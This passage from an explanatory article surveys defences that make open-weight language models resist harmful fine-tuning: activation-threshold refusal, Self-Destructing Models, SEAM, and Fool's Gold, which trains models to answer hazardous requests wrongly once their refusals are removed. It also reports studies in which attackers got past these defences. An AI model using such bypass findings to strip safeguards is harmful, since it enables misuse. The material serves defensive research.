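refuse if |h · m| > limit

For one direction in Llama 3.2 1B, this takes about 2,000 multiplications per token, compared with more than a billion for the model. The operator could adjust the limit, record false alarms and leave the weights unchanged. The overflow has an advantage only when the weights run on software that the developer doesn't control, and in that case whoever holds the weights can remove the trap.

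### Models that collapse when someone retrains them

Another line of work defends against people who hold the weights by making a model lose its abilities when someone trains it for harmful purposes. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make harmful retraining so expensive that an attacker would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they trained a language model that could still learn to identify people's professions from text but mostly failed to learn to identify their gender.

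Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, extended this to chatbots with a method called SEAM. Training moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces its loss on the examples, and SEAM arranges the weights so that progress on harmful examples undoes progress on ordinary ones. The developer trains the model with three terms:

total loss = unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × similarity(g_harmful, g_ordinary)

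The first term makes harmful answers harder to relearn, and the second trains the model to refuse. In the third, g_harmful and g_ordinary are the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples. Their similarity is lowest when they point in opposite directions, so an attacker who follows the harmful gradient moves against the ordinary one.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained the defence on seven categories of harmful content and then attacked Llama 2 7B with examples from seven others. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model gave harmful answers and still averaged 48.9% on general benchmarks, down from 51.6%. The model with SEAM fell from 50.9% to 26.6%, and its harmfulness score was zero because it no longer produced meaningful answers. Unlike a model with Self-Destruct, a model with SEAM could still learn harmless tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, it classified the sentiment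 of film reviews with 94.4% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for the original model.

SEAM doesn't need overflow or depend on the number format in the same way, but it reacts only to training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that an attacker could get past its refusals without fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open models, five of them with related defences though none with SEAM, and found at least one highly effective attack on each model.

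Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals, and trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers once they are gone. In seven of the eight models tested, between 51% and 90% of the answers to hazardous requests then contained a serious error. An attacker who asked repeatedly and compared the answers could recover a correct procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests on one model and 62.5% on another. The defence also fails if the original model is public, so Russinovich proposes it only for models that a developer is releasing for the first time.
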